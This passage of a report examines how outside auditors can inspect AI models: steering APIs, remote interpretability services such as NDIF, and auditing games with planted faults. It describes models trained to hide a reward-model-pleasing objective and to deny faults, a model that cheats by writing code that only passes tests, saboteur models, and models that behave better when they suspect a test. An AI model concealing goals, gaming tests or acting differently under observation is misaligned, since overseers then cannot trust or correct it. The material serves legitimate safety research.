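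There is little public record of the trial. Anthropic's first developer newsletter, sent in July 2024, did not include the Steering API among its product updates. The company seems never to have made the API generally available or announced its end. If any tester used it for an audit, or even for a systematic study, the results are not widely known. This is probably because few people had access, and those who did were not there to audit the model. Confidentiality is probably not the reason, since the terms on publishing were fairly generous.

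### What happened when Anthropic measured steering

In October 2024, Anthropic published a systematic test of its own, *Evaluating feature steering*. Researchers chose 29 features of Claude 3 Sonnet related to social bias and political ideology, steered the model with each one at strengths from −20 to 20, and gave it multiple-choice tests. MMLU and PubMedQA measured general and medical knowledge, to check that the model still worked. BBQ measured nine kinds of social bias, and a further set of questions asked for the model's opinions on abortion and immigration.

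Steering at strengths between −5 and 5 did little damage to the model's knowledge. Beyond that range, its accuracy dropped sharply. The limits were about the same for all 29 features, which surprised the team. The *Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"* (Durmus et al., 2024) shows the decline with a feature labelled "gender bias awareness". The researchers asked the model to complete a sentence beginning "I asked the nurse a question, and". Without steering, it offered several endings, some with "she" and one with "he". At strength 5, it wrote "she" and added a note about nursing being a mostly female profession. At strength 12, it ignored the sentence and rambled about women in elementary teaching.

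Even within the usable range, feature labels were an unreliable guide to the effects of steering. Moving the gender bias awareness feature from −5 to 5 raised the model's gender bias score by 10 per cent, though someone reading only the label might have expected the score to fall. The same change raised the age bias score by 13 per cent, even though the feature doesn't necessarily respond to text about age. The political features also had side effects. A feature for opposition to abortion made anti-abortion answers far more common, as expected, but also raised anti-immigration answers by 21.6 per cent. An immigration feature raised them by only 3.9 per cent.

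A side effect like this has at least three possible explanations. The feature's direction may mix two concepts that the SAE failed to separate. Steering may have disturbed the model's answers generally, as it did when Ember's users turned features up too far. Or the model may associate opposition to abortion with opposition to immigration, as many people do, in which case the side effect is a finding about the model.

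The appendix contains some evidence for the last explanation, from tests in which the team used ordinary prompts to tell the model what views to hold. When told that it generally opposed abortion, the model gave anti-immigration answers 51 per cent of the time, compared with 16 per cent when told that it generally supported abortion rights. The link appeared without steering its activations, so at least part of it seems to come from the model itself. The pattern was inconsistent, however, as telling the model that it strongly supported abortion rights produced 41 per cent, well above the figure for general support.

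In one of the study's more encouraging results, turning a feature for "multiple perspectives and balance" up to 5 cut the bias score for age by 17 per cent and for disability by 7 per cent, without reducing the model's accuracy on BBQ. But the study tested only 29 features out of millions, on one model, with multiple-choice questions. Anthropic also steered the model both while it read each question and while it answered, so some of the effects may come from the model misreading the question.

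*Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found similar damage in a different model, Phi-3 Mini, with a different way of choosing features. Steering the model towards safer behaviour made it refuse more harmless requests and lowered its scores on tests of factual recall and reasoning. The model never refused a question on those tests, so excessive refusal can't explain the lower scores.

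A change in behaviour after steering does not by itself confirm a feature's label. If an auditor amplifies a "deception" feature and the model begins to lie, the auditor should test several strengths, measure abilities that ought to stay the same, and try unrelated features at matching strengths before reporting a mechanism for deception. Comparing the results with ordinary prompting would also help, because steering adds little if a one-line instruction produces the same lies. These checks take many runs. Anthropic's general knowledge test sampled ten answers to each question for each of 29 features at nine strengths, or 2,610 answers per question. An outside auditor could not plan work on that scale around access that might end at any moment.

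Steering can show what a model is able to do when someone changes its activations, and the scam email is good evidence of that. But steered runs, however many, are much weaker evidence of how often the model would do the same thing for an ordinary user, whose messages may never produce such activations. Claims about a deployed product's behaviour still need tests on the unsteered model.

### What the public APIs expose in late 2026

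Ordinary customers of the leading closed models now get less internal data than they did when Anthropic ran its trial. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do not appear to offer activations, features or feature steering through their public APIs, and log-probabilities have become scarce.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 without log-probabilities. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) also rules out custom values for temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next token. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, users have to remove requests for log-probabilities unless they turn reasoning off. Users can't turn it off in Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol, but they can in GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which implies that those three can still return log-probabilities. OpenAI announced no change to these restrictions when it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. The API has a feature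 called "mid-turn steering", but it only lets a user send the model new instructions while it is working.

Google advertised log-probabilities for Gemini, then withdrew them for its 3.X models. In July 2025, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) introduced them on Google's cloud service and declared that the model's reasoning was "no longer a black box". Users later reported that requests for log-probabilities from Gemini 3 and 3.1 had begun to fail. One report, *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, describes the requests as having worked until the day they failed. A customer, J_Kvt, asked on Google's developer forum (*Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*) whether this was a bug. The reply was that the service was working as intended and no longer returned log-probabilities for 3.X models, which leaves it unclear what later Gemini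 models return.

Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) for late September to early November list no option for log-probabilities, features or steering, and they describe some new restrictions. Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October, can reject custom temperature values and prefill, in which the user writes the first words of the model's answer. Auditors use prefill to see whether a model will continue a harmful answer once it has started one. Haiku 5.5 also omits its reasoning text by default, and users who ask to see it get a summary.

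Some audits require many more requests without log-probabilities. Suppose a model that answers without written reasoning says "yes" to a question half the time. A log-probability gives that figure in one request. Estimating it from repeated answers has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / n), which is about 16 percentage points with ten answers. Reducing the error to one point takes 2,500 answers. Anthropic's steering team sampled ten answers per question because collecting log-probabilities would have taken significant engineering work, and it listed this as a weakness of its study.

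The loss of log-probabilities matters less for models that reason before they answer, and restoring them would not restore all of their old value. Such a model might answer "yes" in six of every ten attempts and "no" in the other four, assigning 99 per cent probability to its final word each time. The overall probability of "yes" is (0.6 × 0.99) + (0.4 × 0.01), or about 60 per cent. But the log-probabilities from a single attempt would put "yes" at either 99 per cent or 1 per cent, so an auditor would still have to sample many attempts to estimate the overall figure.

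Anthropic and OpenAI already vet some customers. Anthropic reserves Claude Mythos 5.2 for organisations that pass its verification programmes, and OpenAI separately approves security testers for a model trained for work such as penetration testing. These programmes control access to more sensitive models, and neither company describes them as giving access to the models' internals. But they show that a developer can check customers' identity and purpose, which removes one practical obstacle to offering auditors something like the Beta Steering API on better terms.

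## NDIF and Neuronpedia: non-commercial access to model internals

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a research service developed at Northeastern University, lets users run their own code inside a model, whereas Ember and Anthropic's steering trial had users choose from features the host had prepared. NDIF is free for researchers but hosts only open-weight models. Neuronpedia, a non-profit website, is closer to Ember because people use it to look up and steer features that someone has already found.

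### How a remote experiment runs

Users write their experiments with NNsight, a free extension of PyTorch, the library most researchers use for neural networks. Studying a model's internals usually requires inserting code between the model's own steps, so researchers have had to run the model themselves. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) presents a system in which the researcher describes the experiment and NDIF runs it on a copy of the model that it has already loaded.

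Suppose a researcher wants to know where a model keeps the fact that a landmark is in a certain city. One method, activation patching, copies activations from one run of the model into another:

```python
with model.session(remote=True):
    with model.trace("The Louvre is in the city of"):
        donor = model.model.layers[40].output[:, -1]

    with model.trace("The Colosseum is in the city of"):
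        model.model.layers[40].output[:, -1] = donor
        answer = model.output.logits[0, -1].argmax().save()
```

The first run reads layer 40's activations for the last word, "of", in the sentence about the Louvre. The second run processes the sentence about the Colosseum, but the code overwrites layer 40's activations for "of" with those from the first run. The remaining layers compute from the replacement, and the last line keeps the most probable next token. Without this change, the model should answer "Rome". If it now answers "Paris", the copied activations encoded the city. If it still answers "Rome", the later layers are probably getting the city from earlier words in the sentence, and the researcher can try another layer.

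In the 2024 design, NNsight turned code like this into a graph that recorded each operation and the results it depended on. Reading an activation added a link from the model's computation to the user's, and replacing one added a link back. NDIF's server then merged the user's graph into the model's. The combined graph could not contain a loop, so a user could not insert a value from layer 50 at layer 40 of the same run, because layer 50 depends on layer 40.

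According to NNsight's 2026 guide, the software now compiles the user's code and runs it alongside the model, pausing the code whenever it needs a value that the model hasn't computed yet. This change makes little difference to the user, but it probably makes the code harder for the host to check. A server can check a graph one operation at a time, whereas general-purpose code can do many more things.

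NDIF returns only the values that the user marks with "save". In the example, it returns one number identifying a token, and the layer-40 activations stay on the server. Returning so little data also makes remote work fast. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues tested models of up to 66 billion parameters and found that, for models of about 3 billion parameters or more, NDIF ran patching experiments faster than a researcher's own allocation on a computing cluster.

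### What NDIF allows

An auditor using NDIF can train a probe on the raw activations, compute gradients, or bring an SAE from elsewhere and measure how much of the activations it fails to explain, without being limited to a host's dictionary of features. This comes close to what Casper and colleagues call de facto white-box access. But NDIF's users need to be able to program and to know what they are looking for, although a web app called Workbench runs some experiments without code.

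NDIF also has no dictionary from which to remove dangerous features. Its main safeguards protect users from one another, since many of them share the same copy of a model. According to Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, the server blocks direct access to the weights, permits only whitelisted operations, and tracks each user's consumption. In January 2026, NDIF's technical documentation still included a whitelist of Python modules for remote runs. Users can imitate a change to the weights by altering a layer's output, which leaves the original model intact for the next user. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues acknowledge that this openness could help people exploit a model's vulnerabilities, and they urge responsible use. Stricter filtering would achieve little because anyone can download the same models.

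The US National Science Foundation (NSF) funds NDIF through a grant of $9 million, according to Granted AI, a directory of funding opportunities. NDIF runs on Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois. According to NDIF's *The Fabric*, the NSF-funded computers are open to educational and research users with a US affiliation or a US collaborator. *Remote Execution*, a guide to the separate research tool lmprobe, described access as limited to users based in the United States, so having a US collaborator may not always be enough in practice. It is also unclear whether a commercial audit firm would count as a research user. Anyone in the world can run NNsight on their own hardware.

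In mid-2026, NDIF's *Cracking open AI's black box* listed the 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3.1 as "hot", and Llama 3.1 405B and the 671B DeepSeek R1 as "warm". This presumably means that NDIF keeps the first two loaded and loads the others on request. Limited memory may be the reason. NDIF has one server with eight H200 GPUs, each with 141 gigabytes of memory, or about 1,130 gigabytes in all. Llama 405B needs 810 gigabytes at two bytes per weight and R1 needs about 671 at one byte, so the server can hold either model but not both. NDIF's other 24 GPUs are a smaller type and roughly double the total memory. Even that total would be too little for Kimi K3, the open-weight model that Goodfire has worked on, at one byte per weight.

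NDIF's founders wanted to narrow the gap between the models that researchers study and the best ones available. They examined 184 interpretability papers and found that about 61 per cent of those published since February 2023 used models scoring below 40 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which random guessing scores 25 per cent. Llama 405B and R1 are far more capable than those models. But R1, the newest of the four models on the list, came out in January 2025, so NDIF's users are still studying models well behind the frontier. NDIF counts more than 110 published papers that used it or NNsight, which suggests that it is useful for science, though not necessarily for auditing current products.

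NDIF publishes its code, so other institutions can set up the same service. *eDIF* (Heithoff, Kalogiannis and colleagues, 2025) describes a six-week European pilot at Ansbach University of Applied Sciences in Germany, which chose 16 researchers from 29 applicants. The pilot ran on eight GPUs with 48 gigabytes each. A 70-billion-parameter model took up five of them, and no other model could use the memory left over. Some models crashed when split across GPUs, and downloading activations was slow. Participants still rated the service 4.2 out of 5 for onboarding and ease of use, and by the end of the pilot, daily requests had peaked at over 700.

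### Neuronpedia

Neuronpedia began as a game in which players tried to explain what individual neurons respond to. According to Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream*, players submitted more than 10,000 explanations, half of which scored higher than GPT-4's. In early 2024 the site dropped the game and became a research platform. Users can browse a feature's page, read the texts that activate it most strongly, test it on their own text, and use it to steer a model. Neuronpedia says it hosted "the world's first interpretability and steering API", and Goodfire later made a similar claim for Ember.

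Johnny Lin built Neuronpedia, and Joseph Bloom helped set its direction. At its relaunch, it had a year's funding from the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports work on reducing risks from AI. The non-profit Decode Research now owns Neuronpedia and also maintains SAELens, a toolkit for training SAEs. On its donation page, Decode invites researchers, start-ups and AI companies to copy the permissively licensed code and data and to contribute improvements. If Neuronpedia closed, as Ember did, someone else could put it back online.

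The models on Neuronpedia are also open-weight, even when the method comes from a developer whose own models are closed. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced software that draws attribution graphs, which partly reveal the internal steps a model took towards an answer. Neuronpedia hosts the interface for exploring these graphs. Anthropic developed the method on its own models, but the public tools support only open-weight models from other developers.

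### Why commercial services seldom allow this

Commercial services save money by processing many users' requests together. To generate a token, a GPU has to read the model's weights from its memory, and *Scaling Shapley Energy Attribution to Large LLM Batches* (2026) explains that one reading serves every request in the batch. For a 70-billion-parameter model, the GPU reads about 140 gigabytes at each step. That is 2.8 gigabytes per user when 50 users share the batch, but an experiment that needs the model to itself accounts for all 140. Researchers using Garçon, Anthropic's internal research tool, each needed a separate copy of the model because they could run any code they liked, which made sharing one unsafe.

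Running custom code inside a shared batch is difficult too. The server merges all the users' tokens into one table and may change which users are included at every step. The code must read and change only the rows that belong to its own experiment, because a mistake could reveal or alter another user's conversation.

The techniques that make servers fast also make model internals harder to access. Blum, Silberstein and David (2026) describe two of them in *OrigaMI*. Servers record a sequence of GPU operations in advance and replay it with fixed sizes and memory addresses, so new code can't be added. They also compute attention, the step in which each token draws on earlier ones, in small blocks without writing the scores to main memory, so an auditor who wants the scores has to have them recomputed. SAEs also take up memory that the server could use to handle more requests. For models of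 more than 10 billion parameters spread across several GPUs, *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (2026) describes existing methods for reading and steering activations as largely incompatible with realistic use.

The volume of data is also large. Llama 3.1 70B has 80 layers, each of which produces 8,192 numbers per token. At two bytes per number, that is about 1.3 megabytes per token, or 1.3 gigabytes for a 1,000-token text that itself takes up only a few kilobytes.

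Some of this computing overhead is shrinking. *vLLM.hook* (Ko and Chen, 2026) adds access to internals to vLLM, a popular open-source program for serving models. Checking a small model's attention for prompt injection, in which hidden instructions hijack a model, added about 1 per cent to the running time. A test task took about 2.7 seconds with or without steering, compared with 25 seconds using a standard research library. Blum and colleagues report negligible slowdowns for ten kinds of monitoring and steering on four models, and say that NNsight is too slow for commercial serving.

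However, OrigaMI gets its speed by building the measurements into the server before it starts, then switching them on or off for each request. An auditor who thinks of a new measurement has to ask the host to install it. This suits developers' own monitoring, such as the probes Google uses to detect misuse of Gemini, but it limits outsiders to the measurements the host has installed, a restriction NDIF avoids.

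Engineering constraints explain fairly well why ordinary customers don't get activations. They are a much weaker reason for refusing auditors, who are few enough that a developer could give them a separate copy of the model and accept the inefficiency.

### A middle path that needs a willing developer

In the memo *Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight* (Bau, 2024), NDIF's director argues that a service of this kind offers a middle ground between closed models, which outsiders can't examine, and open models, which nobody can recall after release. Bau's example of an open model is Stable Diffusion, an image generator that people used to make child sexual abuse material after its developer released the weights. With remote access, researchers could study and modify a model in depth while the host kept the only copy and could withdraw it if something went wrong.

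Bau also proposes guarding against theft of the weights by limiting how much data leaves the service. If all users together could download 5 gigabytes a day, moving 810 gigabytes of weights would take more than five months, and a watchful host would notice. Auditors could work under such a limit, but they would have to do almost all their analysis on the server, because the layer outputs for one 1,000-token text come to about 4 gigabytes for a model the size of Llama 405B.

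The argument is sound as far as the technology goes, but NDIF has not yet tested it. Every model on its 2026 list has public weights, so withdrawing one from NDIF would not stop anyone from using it, and no one would gain anything by stealing it. Bau presented open models as the first stage, and Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues encouraged commercial developers to adopt the system, which they thought was technically feasible, but two years later the list still contained no closed model.

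A developer could take part in two ways, and each gives up something Bau wants. It could place its model on NDIF's computers, where a neutral host would run the audits, but it would then have to trust an academic computing centre with its most valuable asset. Or it could run NDIF's software on its own servers, as the Ansbach team did. This would keep the weights in-house, but the host would no longer be neutral, and the developer could monitor auditors and revoke their access, as Anthropic could with its steering testers.

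Bau suggests that developers would benefit because businesses would invest more in products built on models they could inspect and control. That may persuade a company competing for cautious customers, but it gives companies much less reason to let auditors look for faults that might delay a release, and NDIF cannot force them to.

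## Auditing experiments on models with planted faults

People who argue for opening closed models to auditors assume that seeing a model's internals helps auditors find faults. Researchers test this by training a fault into a model, then asking people or AI agents to find it without telling them what it is. Because the researchers know what the fault is, they can count how often auditors find it with each set of tools.

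### The hidden-objective game

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025), from Anthropic and the research programme MATS, started this line of work. According to the newsletter *AI safety at the frontier* (2025), the team trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to please reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training. The team first trained it on synthetic documents about 52 invented biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, and then on chats that exploited 47 of these biases. The model also exploited the other five, which suggests that it had learned a general aim and not just 47 habits. The training also taught it to hide what it was doing.

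Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective. Two had SAEs and quickly found features related to reward-model bias, which revealed the objective. A third team had no SAEs, but it could search the training data and sample from the model in any format. It wrote the opening of a private note from the model to itself about what not to mention, and the model completed it. The fourth team had only ordinary API access and failed.

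The apparent advantage of inside access is hard to interpret because the fourth team lacked the training data and the freedom to choose the format as well as the SAEs, and its failure can't show which of these mattered. The third team's successful method used only the model's outputs, which shows that SAEs weren't necessary. No team had SAEs without also having help from the training data, and with so few teams, differences in skill could also explain the result.

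AI agents can repeat an auditing game many times, which people can't do once they know the answer. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reported that a single agent with chat, data search and interpretability tools found the planted objective in 13 per cent of runs. Single agents tended to fixate on their first idea, and pooling the findings of many agents raised the rate to 42 per cent. Both the interpretability tools and the data search were key to finding the objective.

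*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agents could succeed with an SAE whose own training text included the synthetic documents, but failed with one trained without them. The first SAE may have worked partly as a search engine for the incriminating text. A service like Ember can usually offer only the second kind when it hosts another developer's model, because it will seldom have that developer's training data.

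### Turning activations into text

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who mostly work at Anthropic, built a tool that describes activations in sentences. A natural language autoencoder, or NLA, consists of two language models that train together:

1. The verbaliser, which starts as a copy of the model under study, receives the activations for one token and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens.
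2. The reconstructor, which starts as a copy of the same model's earlier layers, reads only the description and tries to rebuild the activations.
3. Training rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that lead to a close match, and adjusts the reconstructor to make the match closer.

The score is 1 minus the ratio of the reconstruction error to the error from always guessing the average activations. If guessing the average gives an error of 0.5 and the reconstruction gives 0.15, the score is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. Anthropic's NLAs scored around 0.3 to 0.4 after initial training on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, and between 0.6 and 0.8 by the end of training.

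A good score shows that the description contains information about the activations, but the two models could be using a private code in which the sentences don't mean what they appear to mean. To check for this, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. The score fell only slightly each time, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

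The team then gave NLAs to AI agents auditing another model with the same hidden objective. This time neither the NLA nor the SAE was trained on the synthetic documents, a comparison the original game lacked. An agent won if its report established that the model knew it was exploiting documented biases of reward models.

| Training data the agent could search | Effect of adding an NLA | Effect of adding an SAE |
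|---|---|---|
| None | Agents could find the root cause, which earlier tools had not reliably allowed | No reliable gain |
| Only the pretraining text, which included the synthetic documents | No gain, because searching the text already worked well | No reliable gain |
| All of it, including the later training examples | Agents won more often | No reliable gain |

The SAE had features for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected them. The NLA's output sometimes named the fictional study from which the model had learned about the biases. The NLA did not help agents find significantly more of the odd behaviours, but it helped them work out the common cause. Surprisingly, agents with only the pretraining text did better than agents with all the data, who mostly searched the later training examples and so overlooked the pretraining documents.

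This is the best evidence so far that internals can replace training data in an audit, but the test favoured the NLA in two ways. The researchers read activations from the layer where earlier work had located the reward-model concept. When they trained NLAs on a later layer, the output included specific biases but never the concept. An auditor facing an unknown fault would not know which layer to choose. The researchers also changed the grading rules to give credit for evidence from internals, after deciding that the old rules undervalued it. The change was probably fair, but it makes the results harder to compare with earlier ones.

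NLA descriptions also contain many false statements. In one test, the model was reading about Korean historical records, and the NLA description included a false claim that the text mentioned a particular chronicle. Claims about a text's general theme were right more often than claims about specific details, and claims that recurred across several tokens were more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim usually hurt the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to determine whether an individual claim was true. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat throughout training, so longer training may not solve the problem.

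Auditors can catch these errors in claims about the text by reading it, but they can't check claims about the model's intentions that way, and those are the claims they care about most. A verbaliser is itself a capable language model, so it might infer a plausible motive that the activations don't contain. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using NLAs to generate hypotheses and other methods to test them.

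Compute requirements also limit the tool. Describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript would require generating about 5 million tokens, and the researchers consider much longer transcripts impractical. Training an NLA for Gemma-3-27B, a mid-sized open-weight model from Google, took a day and a half on 16 high-end GPUs.

Anthropic released its code for training NLAs, along with trained NLAs for several popular open-weight models, and Neuronpedia hosts a page where anyone can try them. Outsiders still can't run one on Claude. Since the verbaliser is a retrained copy of the model it describes, publishing Claude's verbaliser would reveal something close to Claude's weights. Anthropic could host it and return only the text, but an auditor would have to trust Anthropic's choice of layer and how it trained the verbaliser.

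### AuditBench

One objective in one family of models is a narrow test. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 faulty models from Llama 3.3 70B, the larger of the two models on Ember. They planted 14 behaviours, including flattery, invented citations and a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, using either chats that demonstrated the behaviour or documents that described it. They then used two methods to train the models not to admit to the behaviour (14 × 2 × 2 = 56). In a summary of the work, they report that models trained on documents confessed in response to about 51 per cent of test prompts before this last step. The stronger method of preventing confessions cut this to about 2 per cent.

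The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the faulty model and set that model's system prompt, and the researchers added one tool at a time. At the end of each run, the agent submitted up to ten guesses and succeeded if any was right.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | What the tool needs | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Chat | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with a helper model writing many prompts | Control of the prompt format | 58.0% |
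| Writing the user's side of the conversation, with a helper model | Control of the prompt format | 53.2% |
| Prefilling answers, with a helper model | Control of the prompt format | 51.6% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | Activations | 22.3% |

The best tools did not use the models' internals. Much of their advantage came from the helper model, since the same three techniques without a helper model did no better than chat. Five tools that used internals helped on the easiest group of models, where they raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. On the models with the stronger training against confession, they lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. Steering towards honesty did badly because the steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time investigating them.

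The experiment used the SAEs Goodfire had released for this model, so AuditBench is also the closest thing to a test of Ember as an auditing tool. The SAEs helped little on any group of models. The clearest exception was a model that expressed scepticism whenever users discussed specific AI legislation. On one version of it, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 with the SAE. The SAE showed features for AI governance and regulation, which led the agent to ask about policy. Even here, prefilling with a helper model succeeded in 15 runs.

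In two other cases, the SAE failed for different reasons. One model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treated everyone else normally. None of the tools that read the model's internals helped, probably because they used activations from 50 generic prompts, and a feature can't reveal a trigger that the prompts don't contain. When the agent had the model write the user's messages, the model invented users who worked at Anthropic, which exposed the pattern in 14 or 15 of 16 runs. The other model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that only passed the tests. Its SAE features pointed to competitive programming, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and never looked for this cheating.

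Sheshadri and colleagues call this second problem the tool-to-agent gap, because the agent had the evidence but didn't use it. A more capable auditor than Haiku 4.5, which was a small model even when the study came out, might have used it. The agent also received a filtered list of features, whereas an Ember user could search the dictionary, compare sets of conversations and steer the model. AuditBench therefore probably understates what a skilled person could do with a feature interface, though it is hard to say by how much.

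The result weakens the claim that auditors need activations, but it doesn't show that an ordinary commercial API is enough. The three best tools all depend on controlling the prompt's format, which chat services usually set themselves, and Anthropic's API can now reject prefilled answers for Claude Haiku 5.5. Developers could give vetted auditors this control without exposing any of the model's internals.

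*Pando* (2026), a benchmark of small models with hidden rules for decisions such as whether to buy a car, helps to explain why asking questions works so well. Some models explain their decisions truthfully, some give no explanation and some mislead. When the explanations were truthful, questioning the model matched or beat every method that used its internals. For the other models, *Pando* singles out gradient-based attribution, which uses gradients to estimate how much each part of the input affected the answer. This suggests that access to internals matters most when a model doesn't explain its decisions truthfully, but also that an interface offering features without gradients may provide the wrong kind of access.

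### Faults nobody planted

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested tools that look inside a model on odd behaviours that models had developed on their own. In one case, Gemma-3-27B was explaining a script containing a function called randomNum(max, min), and it misstated the range of numbers the function returns in 26 of 30 attempts. When an AI investigator renamed the parameters a and b, the error appeared in only 1 of 30. The original names had apparently misled the model, and the investigator found this without seeing any activations. A full investigation costs roughly one or two dollars.

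The researchers collected thousands of such cases and turned them into a prediction test. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 read a conversation and a proposed edit to the prompt, then estimated whether the edit would change the behaviour. Some agents could also use an SAE, an NLA or an activation oracle, which is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. None of the three tools led to better predictions than reading the conversation alone. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro also did no better with the tools, and the results did not improve after Claude Fable 5 spent a night improving the instructions and settings for each one.

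The tools' output usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never connected them. The NLA's descriptions stated the causal link for only 0.6 per cent of the edits that changed the behaviour. This is a serious limitation, because auditors generally need to know what causes a fault. However, the test didn't ask agents to discover anything hidden, since the odd behaviour was already visible in the conversation. It also excluded steering, because an agent able to intervene in the model could come close to running the experiment it was supposed to predict. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026) cites the result for activation oracles and describes making inside tools exceptionally useful to agents as an open challenge.

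*Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites a finding that half of oracles' free-form answers are too generic to check. Restricting an oracle to a list of possible answers helps, but an auditor searching for an unknown objective has no such list. The paper also found that an oracle's confidence is somewhat useful for deciding which answers to check first. On all four oracles, a correct answer ranked above a wrong one more than 66% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

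Tools that read a model's internals have done better at explaining faults that people had already noticed. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran an NLA on the conversations and found that the model represented the user as a Russian speaker well before it wrote any Russian. This led them to suspect training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the answer, and they found such examples in the data. An outside auditor with the NLA could have suspected the same cause but would have needed the training data to confirm it.

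NLAs can also detect signs that a model suspects it is being tested, even when it doesn't say so in writing. A model that suspects this may behave better than it would with real users, so its good results mean less. On 10 of 16 standard tests, the NLA found signs of this suspicion in more than 5 per cent of Opus 4.6's answers, and on seven of those ten, the model never mentioned it in writing. Nobody can check directly what the model believed, but the signs mostly became rarer when the researchers made the prompts more realistic, and more common when they steered the model towards thinking it was in a test. On a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, though, the NLA found less suspicion than the model had openly expressed, apparently because the method sampled only 50 tokens from each long answer.

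Anthropic plans to use interpretability tools both to catch faults and to explain them. In December 2026, Lindsey described improving, evaluating and deploying white-box monitoring as increasingly urgent, which implies that the methods still need work. Lindsey also wants to use interpretability to investigate incidents in which models have attacked real systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. The tools are better suited to explaining a known fault, as in these investigations, than to searching for an unknown one.

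### What a feature interface could reveal

Planted faults are easier to find than natural ones in several ways. Narrow fine-tuning changes only a small part of what a model represents, and those changes are often easy to interpret. If the training documents describe the fault in words, the model also learns a concept of the fault that an SAE or NLA can detect. In AuditBench, the average success rate across all tools was 51.3 per cent on the easiest models, which had learned from documents, and 22.2 per cent on the hardest, which had learned from demonstrations. A model may have no such concept for a fault that emerges gradually from ordinary training.

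The agents in these games also knew there was something to find, and in AuditBench they could make nine false accusations and still win. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues ran a more realistic test that included normal models in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (2026). A person working with an AI agent identified all three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of the two normal ones. But the saboteurs had not been trained to conceal themselves, and two normal models are far too few to estimate how often audits raise false alarms.

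In other respects, planted faults may be harder to find than natural ones. Models usually aren't trained not to disclose their natural faults, and many of these faults show up in ordinary use, as the Russian answers did. Planting a fault can also damage the model in ways that make inside tools look worse than they are. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) retrained 80 of *Pando*'s models with a gentler method that preserved more of their general ability. The logit lens, a simple way of reading a model's half-formed predictions from its middle layers, tended to improve most on the models whose general ability recovered most. A tool could therefore fail on a damaged test model and still work on a healthy commercial one.

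A feature interface could most plausibly reveal faults with a distinctive subject that is already active on ordinary prompts, such as the bias against AI regulation. It could also help with a fault someone has already noticed, because the auditor can compare the features on good and bad answers and steer the ones that differ. It is much less likely to reveal a fault with a rare trigger, unless the auditor happens to include the trigger in a prompt. It is also unlikely to reveal an objective that connects many small habits, since the SAE in the hidden-objective tests revealed the chocolate habit but not the objective behind it.

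## How access trades against data and computing power

The experiments on planted faults compared one tool with another. They leave open whether an auditor who can't see a model's activations could compensate by asking the model more questions or using more computing power. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured this in three simulated audits.

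### A grid of simulated auditors

The researchers replaced the auditor with a small neural network and trained it on cases whose answers they already knew. They call this network a probe, although it doesn't always see activations. They varied three resources:

- access, meaning how far into the model the probe can see, from the output alone to the probabilities and then the hidden layers, starting with the last
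- data, meaning the number of queries
- compute, meaning the number of parameters in the probe

Goyal and colleagues trained and scored a probe 64 times at every combination, with different random choices each time. They then drew curves through the combinations that scored equally well. If a curve runs from high access with few queries to low access with many, it shows how many extra queries an auditor needs to make up for less access. If no such curve exists, extra queries can't replace access. The scores are lower bounds, because a better method might score higher with the same resources.

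### Fairness gaps

In the first study, the probe estimated a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. If a model approves 60 per cent of one group and 45 per cent of the other, its gap is 0.15. The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers with different gaps and gave the probe 4 to 100 queries per estimate. They scored it by mean absolute error, the average distance between the estimated and true gaps.

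Larger probes cut the error by 0.02 to 0.10. For probes with at least 10,000 parameters, extra queries cut it by 0.04 to 0.10. Seeing further into the model cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

This makes sense because a fairness gap is a property of a model's outputs, and the difficulty is sampling enough of them. Suppose a model answers yes half the time and an auditor compares the averages of two groups. With two queries per group, the standard error is √(0.25/2 + 0.25/2) = 0.5, which is too large to be useful. With 50 per group, it falls to √(0.25/50 + 0.25/50) = 0.1. A probe that has learned from other models can beat this comparison, but it is limited by the same shortage of data.

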